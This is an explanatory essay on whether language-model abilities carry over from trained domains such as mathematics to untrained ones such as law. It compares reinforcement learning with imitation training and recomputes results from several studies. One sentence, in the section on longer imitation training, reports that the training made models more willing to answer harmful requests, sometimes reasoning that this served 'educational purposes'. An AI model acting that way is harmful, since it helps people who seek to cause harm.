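# Whether AI systems carry abilities from trained domains to new ones

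## What it means for an ability to carry over to a new domain

Developers train large language models, which are programs that produce text, in several rounds, some of which concentrate on one kind of task, such as mathematics or programming. Suppose a developer trains a model on many mathematics problems, rewarding every correct answer, and afterwards the model also scores higher on a test of legal questions. The mathematics may have taught it a habit that also helps in law, such as checking each condition of a rule before drawing a conclusion. Or the developer's training may have included legal questions all along, and the mathematics had little to do with the higher score. The model may also have been able to answer many of the legal questions already, but did so less often before.

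A computer can mark a mathematics answer for almost nothing, but marking a legal opinion takes a lawyer. If abilities carry over, developers can train where marking is cheap and expect gains elsewhere. If they mostly don't, someone has to build training material for each line of work. The evidence comes from controlled training experiments, comparisons of specialised and general systems, abilities that developers say they did not train, tests meant to make preparation useless, and how laboratories buy training tasks.

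### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection taken mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text and does little else. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

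Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example answers. After training on enough pairs of questions and good answers, the model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. For law, the pairs might be exam questions with a lawyer's worked solutions.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts at a problem, perhaps sixteen, instead of imitating a supplied answer. A program compares each final result with the known solution, and training makes the attempts that passed more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under this name, restricts it to tasks whose outcome a program can verify, such as mathematics.

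No program can check whether one letter to a client is clearer or kinder than another. For such tasks, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model, the reward model, to score whole answers as those people would. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The scores are a noisy estimate of what people want. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers didn't use a reward model because a program could check every training problem, and a reward model's noise might have overwhelmed the signal.

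Developers vary the order of these stages and repeat some of them. All training after pretraining is called post-training, and the model that a given round starts from is that round's base model, even if it has already had some post-training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use "base model" for both of their starting points, a pretrained model and one that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. A tuned base model may already have had legal training that the experimenters did not choose.

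### Domains and their borders

A domain is a family of tasks that share subject matter and methods, such as contest mathematics or legal question answering. Researchers decide where one domain ends and another begins, and their choice can change the conclusion. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts its tests into mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes law, medicine and finance. If a model trained on medical questions improves at law, the gain is within-domain under this scheme, but a researcher who treats law and medicine as separate domains would report it as transfer.

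The word "domain" has long been hard to apply. Machine-learning theory formally defines a domain as a space of possible inputs and a probability distribution over them. *Towards a continuous modeling of natural language domains* (2016) repeats that definition but argues that real text does not divide into separate domains. For example, researchers often treat a standard collection of Wall Street Journal text as one domain, although it contains both news stories and lists of stock prices. People also find it hard to sort text into domains. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024), Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues asked annotators to label sentences by genre. All three who saw the line "Is that all that's left?" labeled it as conversation, but it came from a work of fiction, which can also contain dialogue.

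Transfer is the change that training on one domain causes in performance on another. If a model is trained on mathematics and tested on law, transfer is positive if its law score rises, zero if the score stays the same, and negative if it falls, which researchers often call forgetting. Near transfer is between similar domains, and far transfer is between dissimilar ones. *EffiReason-Bench* (2025) classifies going from one set of mathematics problems to another as near, and going from logic questions to common-sense questions as far, although it puts worked examples in the prompt and involves no training. Most people would consider transfer from mathematics to law far.

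Whether a task is in-domain or out-of-domain depends on the round of training in question. Law is out-of-domain for a round on mathematics, even if an earlier round included many contracts. To measure transfer, researchers keep one domain out of training and test the system on it. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, describes two problems with choosing this held-out domain. If the training tasks demonstrate the procedure that the test requires, the system may improve merely by reusing a template. If the training and test tasks have nothing in common, a failure to improve shows only that there was nothing to carry over.

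Researchers also describe inputs as "out of distribution", meaning unlike what the training data contain. For current language models this can only be a matter of degree, because pretraining data include a little of almost everything. A wholly new input requires tight control of the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch, letter by letter, on machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so that a misspelt word can be treated as wholly new. A legal question put to a commercial model is not new in this sense, since statutes, judgments and exam guides are all over the web. Calling law an untrained domain can only mean that no training after pretraining targeted it.

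### Transfer or coverage

Coverage is the rival explanation to transfer: the model does well at law because its training included law, or something very close to it. (Cheng and colleagues use the same word for something else, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts.)

The crudest form of coverage is contamination, where the training data contains test questions or near copies of them. Developers usually look for copies by searching for runs of identical text, which can miss reworded questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls a training example a semantic duplicate of a test question when learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. Two exercises that both require code to flatten a nested list would qualify, whatever their wording. Training on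 such duplicates is called soft contamination. If it raises the score on the rest of the same test but not on related tests, the paper calls the generalisation shallow. A researcher who ran only the one test could easily mistake this for deeper generalisation.

Developers can also cover a test's material in training deliberately and legitimately. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the phrase "training on the test task" for any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation into training. A developer might add question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choose the pretraining text that yields better benchmark scores. Neither practice leaks test questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard them as malpractice. The blogger shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that a description of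 the test is now enough to train for it, given the money to create targeted data. Some developers already organise post-training by domain. Lambert describes recipes that train nine or more specialists and then merge their skills into one final model.

The two explanations predict different results in a domain that nobody trained on. If abilities transfer, mathematics training should raise the score there too, probably more if the domain's methods resemble those of mathematics. If coverage accounts for the gains, the score there should stay roughly the same while scores rise in every domain the developer trained on. A single high legal score is consistent with both explanations, so one needs to know which domains were in the training, and Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Both explanations may also be partly right, with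 most of the legal ability coming from legal data and a little from mathematics.

### Abilities that the model already had

Elicitation means bringing out an ability that the base model already had rather than teaching it a new one. Suppose the model learned a lot of law in pretraining but tended to answer legal questions without working through them. Training that rewards correct mathematics then leads it to write out its steps. It starts doing the same with legal questions and gets more of them right, though it has learned no more law.

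By the causal definition, a gain like this is transfer, since the mathematics round caused it. It also resembles coverage, because the legal knowledge came from legal text. Cheng and colleagues point out that when training on mathematics improves another domain, the model may have acquired new ways to reason or may only have become more likely to use old ones. They analyse this with a simplified model that picks a strategy and then carries it out. Rewards on mathematics change how often it picks each strategy. Without learning a new strategy, the model can score higher in law if the favoured strategies also work there, or lower if law needs strategies that the rewards made it pick less often.

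One way to test for elicitation is to give the base model many attempts at each legal question. If a correct answer appears in a thousand tries, the base model already had the ability in some sense, and training made it more reliable. But a thousand random guesses at a question with four options will almost certainly include the right one, and a line of reasoning absent from a thousand samples might still appear in the next thousand.

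Researchers disagree about how much of post-training is elicitation, which means drawing out abilities the model gained in pretraining. Lambert has argued that most of it is, but he now thinks this view fits light tuning better than frontier models, whose developers use far more computation for reinforcement learning. The distinction matters for forecasting because gains from pure elicitation should run out. For example, if training on mathematics improves a model's legal work only by drawing out legal knowledge it already has, further training on mathematics should stop helping once the model uses that knowledge reliably.

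### Intervention and observation

In an observational study, a researcher tests two finished models on law, one with heavy mathematics training and one without, and compares their scores. In an intervention, the researcher trains a single base model on mathematics alone and tests it on law before and after.

Only the intervention can isolate a cause, because finished models differ in size, pretraining text, training method and much else, and any of these could produce a gap in legal scores. Hu and colleagues compared existing models, but these had often been trained on a mixture of domains, with different algorithms and settings. So they also trained three copies of one base model with the same settings, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive problems. They then tested all three copies on the same benchmarks, including LegalBench, which measures legal reasoning.

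Comparisons of finished models are still useful, since outsiders cannot rerun the training of a commercial system. To make them fairer, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same fine-tuning on the relevant kind of task before comparing scores. If one model led only because it had more practice, its lead should shrink once all of them have had plenty.

Interventions also have weaknesses. A result for one small base model may not hold for a model a hundred times larger, and a before-and-after comparison cannot by itself distinguish a new skill from one the model already had and training merely elicited. The results also depend on what the base model learned earlier. Spiesberger and colleagues write that true hold-out, meaning a strict separation of training and test data verified on open training data, "has never been tried" with language models.

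### The spillover ratio

Often the size of the transfer matters more than its sign. The spillover ratio sets it against the obvious alternative, which is to train on the target domain directly:

spillover ratio = (gain on law from training on mathematics) ÷ (gain on law from training on law)

In a hypothetical example, a base model gets 50 of 100 legal questions right. After training on mathematics, it gets 54. Another copy of the same base model, trained for equally long on legal questions, gets 70. The gains are 4 and 20, so the ratio is 0.2, meaning that mathematics training raised the legal score a fifth as much as legal training did. If mathematics training had lowered the score to 48, the ratio would be −0.1.

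Measuring either gain in the ratio, cross-domain or direct, requires an intervention. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) uses a suitable design. It trains on each of several domains in turn and tests the resulting models on all of them, so every cross-domain gain can be compared with the gain from training directly on the tested domain.

Other measures use different denominators and are easy to confuse. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the Transferability Index, which divides the relative gain elsewhere by the relative gain in mathematics, with each averaged over the tests in its group. In the example above, 4 points on a base of 50 is a relative gain of 8 per cent. If the same training raised the mathematics score from 40 to 60, a relative gain of 50 per cent, the index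 is 8 divided by 50, or 16 per cent. This shows how large the gain in law was compared with the gain in mathematics, but not whether legal training would have done better. An older measure, the transfer ratio in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), divides final performance with transfer by final performance without it, so it compares levels of performance rather than gains, unlike the spillover ratio.

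The spillover ratio can be misleading when the direct gain is small. Suppose a base model has already had so much legal training that another round raises its law score only from 80 to 81. If a round of mathematics training also adds one point, perhaps because the model now lays out its answers more clearly, the ratio is 1. That doesn't show that mathematics training prepares a model for law as well as legal training does. Outsiders also can't measure either gain for most commercial models, because doing so requires access to the base model and control over its further training.

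## Training one model on mathematics alone

Huan and colleagues, who devised the Transferability Index, studied whether models that had become better at mathematics had also become better at other things. They first compared models released by other developers. The comparison suggested that the training method mattered most, so they trained several copies of one model on mathematics alone, using a different method for each.

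### A comparison of released models

Huan and colleagues tested over 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on twelve benchmarks in three groups. Four benchmarks test only mathematics: MATH500, OlympiadBench, and the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Four test what they call other reasoning: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (exams for healthcare specialists). They call the last four "non-reasoning" because a model should be able to answer without working through steps: CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), IFEval (instructions that a program can check), HaluEval (spotting made-up facts) and MC-TACO (common sense about time).

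The models differed more by training method than by size or family. Nine of the models in the published index table learned by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. All nine had a negative index on the non-reasoning tasks, from −3.1 to −166.3, meaning they got worse at those tasks while improving at mathematics. Six models learned by reinforcement learning, and five of them had a positive index on the same tasks. The difference was much smaller on the other reasoning tasks, where all six reinforcement-learning models and eight of the nine supervised fine-tuning models had a positive index.

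However, the two groups also had different starting points. Seven of the nine imitation models started from models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions, while all six reinforcement-learning models started from models that had only been pretrained. A tuned model has more instruction-following ability to lose. OpenThinker2-7B, an imitation model, fell from 80.0 to 47.7 on IFEval, while SimpleRL-7B, a reinforcement-learning model, rose from 47.4 to 48.4. The first result counts as a large loss and the second as a small gain, although the two models finished within a point of each other. DAPO-Qwen-32B, the only reinforcement-learning model with a negative non-reasoning index, had the highest starting IFEval score of the six, 83.8, and fell to 59.8.

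### The controlled experiment

To remove such differences, Huan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For imitation, they had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, solve the problems, discarded the solutions with wrong final answers, and trained a copy to reproduce the rest. Qwen3-32B can think at length before answering or answer directly, so they made two imitation models, one from each kind of solution.

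Another copy was trained with reinforcement learning. It generated 16 attempts at each problem, and only correct final answers were rewarded. The algorithm, GRPO, reinforced attempts that scored above the group's average. This copy was given no worked solutions. All the copies went through the problems about one and a half times.

The table gives the preprint's scores in per cent. The last column, which is not in the preprint, shows the gain from reinforcement learning divided by the base model's score.

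| Benchmark | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, thinking | Imitation, direct | Relative gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 328% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 309% |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 21% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 35% |
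| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 37% |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 511% |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 7% |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 182% |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 9% |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 1% |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 14% |

Reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score from 13.0 to 55.7, and imitating the thinking solutions did almost as well. In programming, however, the LiveCodeBench score rose from 29.7 to 40.6 with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.9 with imitation. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the reinforcement-learning model went from 69.2 to 70.0 and the thinking imitation model dropped to 42.3. IFEval has only a little over 500 prompts, so a gain of 0.8 points is too small to count as an improvement, but reinforcement learning on mathematics did no visible harm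 to instruction following.

All copies started from the same base model and used the same problems, so the differences between them should come from the training method. The methods differed in whose answers the model learned from and also in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. The rate was fifty times higher for imitation.

Some of the apparent forgetting may not be a loss of ability. Huan and colleagues also tested Alibaba's own finished version of Qwen3-14B, which can think first or answer directly, depending on the prompt. With thinking, it scored 42.9 on IFEval and 5.5 on HaluEval, about as badly as the imitation models. Without thinking, it scored 90.5 and 70.7. The parameters were the same in both tests, so this model hadn't forgotten how to follow instructions. Either the long thinking interfered with the answer or the scoring handled it badly.

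An example in the appendix shows how thinking can keep a model from completing a task. The prompt asked for a resignation email and required the model to repeat the request word for word first. The reinforcement-learning model did so. The imitation model began with "Okay, so I need to write an email", went over the instructions repeatedly for more than 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and never wrote the email. But thinking can't fully explain the imitation model's low scores on IFEval and HaluEval, because the model that imitated direct answers scored just as low.

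The experiment is also small, with one base model trained for 140 steps, and commercial developers use far more computation. Leaked test questions or better adherence to the answer format can also raise a Qwen model's scores.

### Recomputing the Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise these scores with their index, which averages relative gains, like those in the table's last column, within each group of benchmarks:

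Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere ÷ average relative gain in mathematics)

For reinforcement learning, the preprint reports an index of 79.6 on other reasoning tasks and 29.3 on non-reasoning tasks. A reader could easily take the first figure to mean that planning, science, medicine and programming together gained about 80 per cent as much as mathematics did. The arithmetic that follows uses the scores in the table and is not in the preprint.

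The four mathematics gains are 328, 309, 45 and 21 per cent, which average 176 per cent. The four non-reasoning gains are 182, 9, 1 and 14 per cent, which average 51.6 per cent. Dividing 51.6 by 176 gives 29.3 per cent, which matches the published figure. The other reasoning gains are 35, 37, 511 and 7 per cent, which average 147.6 per cent. Dividing 147.6 by 176 gives about 84 per cent, but the published figure is 79.6 per cent.

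One benchmark dominates each result. ACPBench rose by 54.7 points from a base of 10.7, a relative gain of 511 per cent. The same 54.7 points on top of HeadQA's base score of 37.6 would have been a relative gain of 145 per cent. Because the formula divides by the starting score before averaging, a test on which the base model did very badly can outweigh all the others. ACPBench supplies 87 per cent of the total for other reasoning, and CoQA, with a base score of 10.0, supplies 88 per cent of the total for non-reasoning tasks. Leaving out these two tests changes the index a great deal:

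| Model and task group | Published | Recomputed | Without ACPBench or CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, other reasoning | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |
| Imitation (thinking), other reasoning | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, non-reasoning | 29.3 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Imitation (thinking), non-reasoning | −41.2 | −41.2 | −37.4 |

In the recomputed figures, the thinking imitation model transfers slightly better to other reasoning than the reinforcement-learning model, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning transfers better. Without ACPBench, transfer to other reasoning looks much smaller, but the results support that conclusion, because the reinforcement-learning model shows some transfer and the imitation model shows none.

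The ACPBench gain in particular is questionable because all three trained copies scored between 65 and 70, regardless of training method. This suggests that the base model could already plan reasonably well but often failed to answer in the expected form.

The denominator has the same weakness as the numerator. The two AIME exams, with base scores of 13.0 and 9.3, account for about 90 per cent of the mathematics total. The index can also become very large when the gain in mathematics is small. The model that imitated direct answers improved least at mathematics, and its published index on other reasoning is 741.5. The formula is undefined when the base model scores zero, as Llama-3.1-8B did on both AIME exams.

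Even the base model's scores are uncertain. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model as Huan and colleagues and got 77.8 on MATH500, compared with 60.4, and 54.7 on HaluEval, compared with 35.7. Because the base score varies this much between two laboratories' test set-ups, it is a poor denominator.

In percentage points, which are easier to interpret, reinforcement learning raised scores on the four mathematics tests by 26 on average. It raised scores on the other reasoning tests by about 10 points, excluding ACPBench, and on the non-reasoning tests by 4, excluding CoQA. It seems fairer to say that the training transferred modestly to science and programming and very little to the rest.

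### Why reinforcement learning might change a model less

Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just written. Imitation is usually off-policy, because the answers come from another source. According to *On-Policy Distillation*, an explainer from the AI company Thinking Machines, that source can be a stronger "teacher" model, whose intermediate thinking steps become part of the training text.

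Suppose the teacher starts a step with "Hmm" where the base model would almost always write "First". Training the model to imitate the teacher makes "Hmm" more probable, along with the teacher's other stylistic habits, whether or not they help with mathematics. Because the same parameters produce every answer, these changes can spread to emails and conversations. Under reinforcement learning, the model would rarely write "Hmm" at that point, so training would rarely reinforce it. Reinforcement learning mostly shifts the balance among ways of answering that the model already uses. But the reward doesn't show where an attempt went wrong, so Thinking Machines considers reinforcement learning inefficient for many applications.

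Huan and colleagues looked for this difference in the models' outputs. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

x runs over the possible next tokens, and P and Q are the probabilities that two models assign to them. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly. On MATH500, the divergence from the base model was 0.084 for the reinforcement-learning model and 0.372 for the model that imitated direct answers. On IFEval, which has little to do with the training problems, the values were 0.019 and 0.283. Reinforcement learning sometimes includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, but Huan and colleagues had switched it off, so it can't explain why the reinforcement-learning model changed so little.

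The researchers also had each trained model write answers, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token. The average shift in rank was 0.98 for reinforcement learning and 10.6 for imitation of direct answers. In one example, both models correctly solved a puzzle about the weights of imaginary objects. The reinforcement-learning model's answer had 15 tokens that had changed rank, mostly words such as "define" and "add". The imitation model's answer had 390, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively". These counts exaggerate the difference because the imitation model's answer was much longer, so more tokens could shift.

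The evidence from inside the models is weaker. Huan and colleagues recorded the activations (the numbers each layer computes) for the same questions before and after training. They reduced these to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and measured how far the average point had moved. On mathematics questions, it moved 8.5 units with reinforcement learning, compared with 19.2 and 21.4 with the two kinds of imitation.

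But internal distance, at least as measured here, is a poor guide to what a model has forgotten. On non-reasoning tasks, the reinforcement-learning model and the thinking imitation model moved nearly the same distance, 36.9 and 38.2. The reinforcement-learning model's average score on those tasks rose from 45.7 to 53.2, while the imitation model's fell to 21.1. Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B had moved much further, by 129.8, and with direct answers it beat the reinforcement-learning model on all four tests.

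In the version of their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Huan and colleagues put less weight on reinforcement learning. They conclude that on-policy training is what helps abilities transfer, whether the training signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning. If so, developers could keep using supervised data as long as training also uses the model's own outputs. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) proposes one such method. At each position in a worked example, the current model samples several candidates for the next token, and the example's actual token determines the reward for each candidate.

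However, reinforcement learning doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026) proposes a method that brings general material back into reinforcement learning and shifts effort towards whichever objectives the model is doing badly on. This method would be largely unnecessary if reinforcement learning preserved general abilities by itself. Preserving old abilities is also easier than improving them, and Hu and colleagues found that gains from reinforcement learning can vanish in domains that need different patterns of reasoning.

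### What happens when imitation continues for longer

Ren and colleagues argue that some of the reported failures of imitation come from stopping training too early. They first reproduced the weak transfer by training Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass over 20,480 mathematics problems with long thinking solutions from Qwen3-32B. The model improved substantially at mathematics but only a little at programming and science, and it got worse at following instructions. A lower learning rate made the transfer even weaker, so the high learning rate Huan and colleagues used for imitation probably didn't cause their result.

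They then trained on the set for eight passes. Several scores outside mathematics fell at first but ended above the base model's. LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5 to 55.1, GPQA-Diamond from 44.1 to 63.3, and IFEval from 64.2 to 68.9. Huan and colleagues stopped after one and a half passes, which may well have been during the dip.

Answer length fits this account. Answers got much longer early in training and shortened later, and performance tended to be worst when they were longest. In the early stage, models often tried one unproductive approach after another, much like the imitation model that never wrote the resignation email.

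Repetition itself seems to help. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes through about 2,500 problems with one pass through about 20,000, keeping the number of updates and the examples per update equal. The model trained on the smaller set scored 61.7 on AIME 2024 and 59.9 on GPQA-Diamond, while the one trained on the larger set scored 48.0 and 46.8. But too much training, with sixteen passes at a high and constant learning rate, lowered scores broadly, including in mathematics.

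The recovery also depends on the model and on the quality of the solutions it is trained on. InternLM2.5-20B, from a different family, improved at programming and science but still ended below its starting point on IFEval, at 46.9 against 51.1. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the solutions but not their useful habits. Training on poor solutions harmed even Qwen3-14B-Base, which fell from 37.5 to 20.4 on LiveCodeBench after eight passes through the NuminaMath set. The training also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after they had reasoned that the answer would serve "educational purposes".

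These results make it hard to argue that imitation inherently fails to transfer. They don't show which method transfers better, because reinforcement learning might also improve further with longer training.

We can also calculate the spillover ratio from Ren and colleagues' scores, but not from Huan and colleagues' experiment, which had no copy trained directly on programming. Ren and colleagues trained another copy on about 20,000 programming problems with the same schedule, and it scored 66.9 on LiveCodeBench. Mathematics training raised the LiveCodeBench score by 17.6 points and programming training raised it by 29.4, a ratio of 0.60. In the other direction, programming training raised the AIME 2024 score from 14.7 to 60.3 and mathematics training raised it to 66.0, a ratio of 0.89. Both ratios are rough because the programming solutions came from a separate public collection and may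 differ in quality from the mathematics solutions.

Ratios this high suggest that much of what the model learned was common to both subjects. Ren and colleagues tested this idea by training Qwen3-14B-Base only on long solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model's score rose from 77.8 to 91.5 on MATH500, from 37.5 to 43.8 on LiveCodeBench and from 44.1 to 53.0 on GPQA-Diamond. The game involves no science or programming, so the researchers suggest that the model learned general procedures such as checking its work and backtracking from dead ends. But its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 64.2 to 61.3.

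## Eighteen open models tested outside their training domains

Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen3-14B's scores on all eight of their tests outside mathematics. Hu and colleagues, however, concluded that reinforcement learning helps little outside the domains used in training. They write in the abstract of their 2026 conference paper that the gains "generalize inconsistently". Their evidence comes from a comparison of released models and a controlled experiment, and both need closer examination before they can be compared with the Qwen3-14B result.

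### Released models against their base models

Hu and colleagues started from 466 models on the download site Hugging Face in April 2025. They kept models whose developers had used reinforcement learning and disclosed the training data, then added other sizes of the same models. This gave 18 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers compared each model with its base model on 16 benchmarks. Four test mathematics, seven test programming, and five test knowledge-intensive reasoning: PubMedQA and MedQA (medicine), LegalBench (law), FinBench (finance) and TabFact (checking statements against a table).

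On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in-domain and lost 3.19 points out-of-domain, but results varied greatly between models. The table gives each model's change in percentage points. AZR stands for Absolute Zero Reasoner.

| Model | Trained on | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AZR-Coder-14B | code | +25.01 | +24.34 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | instruction following | +7.07 | +13.22 |
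| OREAL-7B | mathematics | −0.41 | +8.44 |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | code | +4.61 | +4.01 |
| AZR-Coder-3B | code | −6.27 | +2.55 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | mathematics | +5.40 | +1.67 |
| OREAL-32B | mathematics | +0.61 | −0.04 |
| Open-RS3 | mathematics | −0.59 | −0.34 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | mathematics | +4.31 | −1.33 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | code, mathematics | +11.62 | −3.70 |
| Thespis-8B | chat | −26.01 | −4.73 |
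| Fin-o1-14B | finance | −3.60 | −5.43 |
| ZR1-1.5B | code, mathematics | +2.82 | −5.47 |
| DeepCoder-14B | code | −1.87 | −5.68 |
| Arcee-Maestro-7B | code, mathematics | −4.27 | −7.39 |
| AZR-Coder-7B | code | +30.12 | −23.31 |
| Skywork-o1-8B | code, mathematics | +6.96 | −26.41 |
| Fino1-8B | finance | −3.84 | −27.89 |

Six of the 18 models improved out-of-domain, and eight got worse even in their training domain. The median changes, which are not in the paper, are about +1.7 in-domain and −2.5 out-of-domain. Thirteen models did better in-domain than out-of-domain, so there is a weak tendency in the direction Hu and colleagues describe.

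Some of the largest changes probably have little to do with reasoning. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the base model of AZR-Coder-7B, scored 0.5 per cent on MBPP, a set of easy programming exercises, while the 3-billion-parameter version scored 67.3 per cent. The scoring program probably couldn't use the larger model's answers, since it's hard to believe that model knew so much less about programming. Reinforcement learning took the 7B model to 76.8 per cent, which counts as in-domain improvement. Similarly, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 4.3 per cent on TabFact, where guessing "true" or "false" at random would score about 50 per cent. Its trained version scored 64.7 per cent, which contributes to the largest out-of-domain gain in the table. The same problem probably explains some drops after training, such as Skywork-o1-8B's fall from 64.2 to 7.1 per cent on TabFact.

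Leaving out the three AZR models cuts the average in-domain gain from 2.87 points to 0.19, while the average out-of-domain loss grows to 4.07.

(One very low score is a misprint. Hu and colleagues' text gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 3.26 per cent on PubMedQA, but their full results give 0.326, or 32.6 per cent. The questions take yes, no or maybe as an answer, so that is about the level of guessing.)

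The averages also depend heavily on one test, LegalBench. Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of questions multiplied by the number of times they ran it. Fino1-8B lost an average of 27.89 points out-of-domain. It lost 32.4 points on LegalBench and no more than 20 on any other out-of-domain test, so LegalBench must carry well over half of the weight. The three models at the bottom of the table lost between 27 and 44 points on LegalBench. The other 15 models gained an average of 1.3 points across all out-of-domain tests.

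Score differences between a released model and its base model may come from training other than the kind the study lists. Hu and colleagues list Nemotron-Nano-8B as trained on instruction following, yet it scores 56.2 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 2.9 for its base model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That gain reflects everything Nvidia did to the base model. If Nvidia also trained it on worked mathematics solutions, most of the apparent transfer is the result of direct training on mathematics. Losses are uncertain for the same reason. Skywork-o1-8B and Fino1-8B start from the same Meta model, and if their developers used imitation before reinforcement learning, the imitation may have caused the forgetting.

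### One small model trained in three ways

The controlled experiment avoids most of these problems by using three copies of one base model. The base model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek's much larger R1. The researchers trained each copy on 40,000 problems, going through them once. The first copy received mathematics problems, the second programming problems, and the third problems from other subjects, excluding questions that only required recalling a fact.

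The mathematics copy improved by 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 points elsewhere. It did transfer to programming, where scores rose on six of the seven tests. HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, went from 65.2 to 68.9 per cent, and MBPP from 47.4 to 51.4. The programming copy's average in mathematics did not rise.

Training on the other subjects helped with mathematics. Under Hu and colleagues' weighting, the knowledge copy gained about 1.4 points on the four mathematics tests, and the mathematics copy gained 3.1. The spillover ratio is therefore roughly 0.46, although both gains are too small for the second digit to be reliable.

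Neither mathematics nor programming did much for the knowledge-intensive tests. These are the scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | Base model | Mathematics copy | Programming copy | Knowledge copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| LegalBench | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| TabFact | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |

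The law score hardly changed, the finance score fell, and the two medical scores moved in opposite directions. So for this model, mathematics training didn't transfer to law or finance. But the knowledge copy did no better, and on finance it did worst of all. The claim that a skill failed to carry over from mathematics to law would be stronger if some training had raised the legal score. Here the direct gain, which is the denominator of the spillover ratio, is zero or negative. The knowledge copy's average reward rose by 71 per cent during training, so it was learning something, but whatever it learned didn't show up on these five tests. Perhaps a model with 1.5 billion parameters contains too little knowledge of law and medicine for reinforcement learning to work with, or the training problems were too unlike the tests.

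The mathematics copy's average loss of 1.81 points also depends on the weighting. Its scores rose on eight of the 12 out-of-domain tests and fell on four, with drops of more than 0.3 points only on FinBench and MedQA. If every test counts equally, its out-of-domain average rose by about 0.5 points.

Hu and colleagues report that many of their differences are statistically significant, but they treated the 16 attempts at each AIME problem as separate observations and didn't account for how much results would vary if they repeated the training. This may matter, because two mathematics runs from the same base model had very different MATH500 scores after one pass through the data. The first scored 87.1 per cent and a longer one scored 72.6, compared with 84.2 for the base model. All four checkpoints of the longer run scored between 72.6 and 73.0, so I would guess that the scoring changed rather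 than that the model lost ability. Still, the 14.5-point gap between the runs is bigger than nearly every transfer effect in the experiment.

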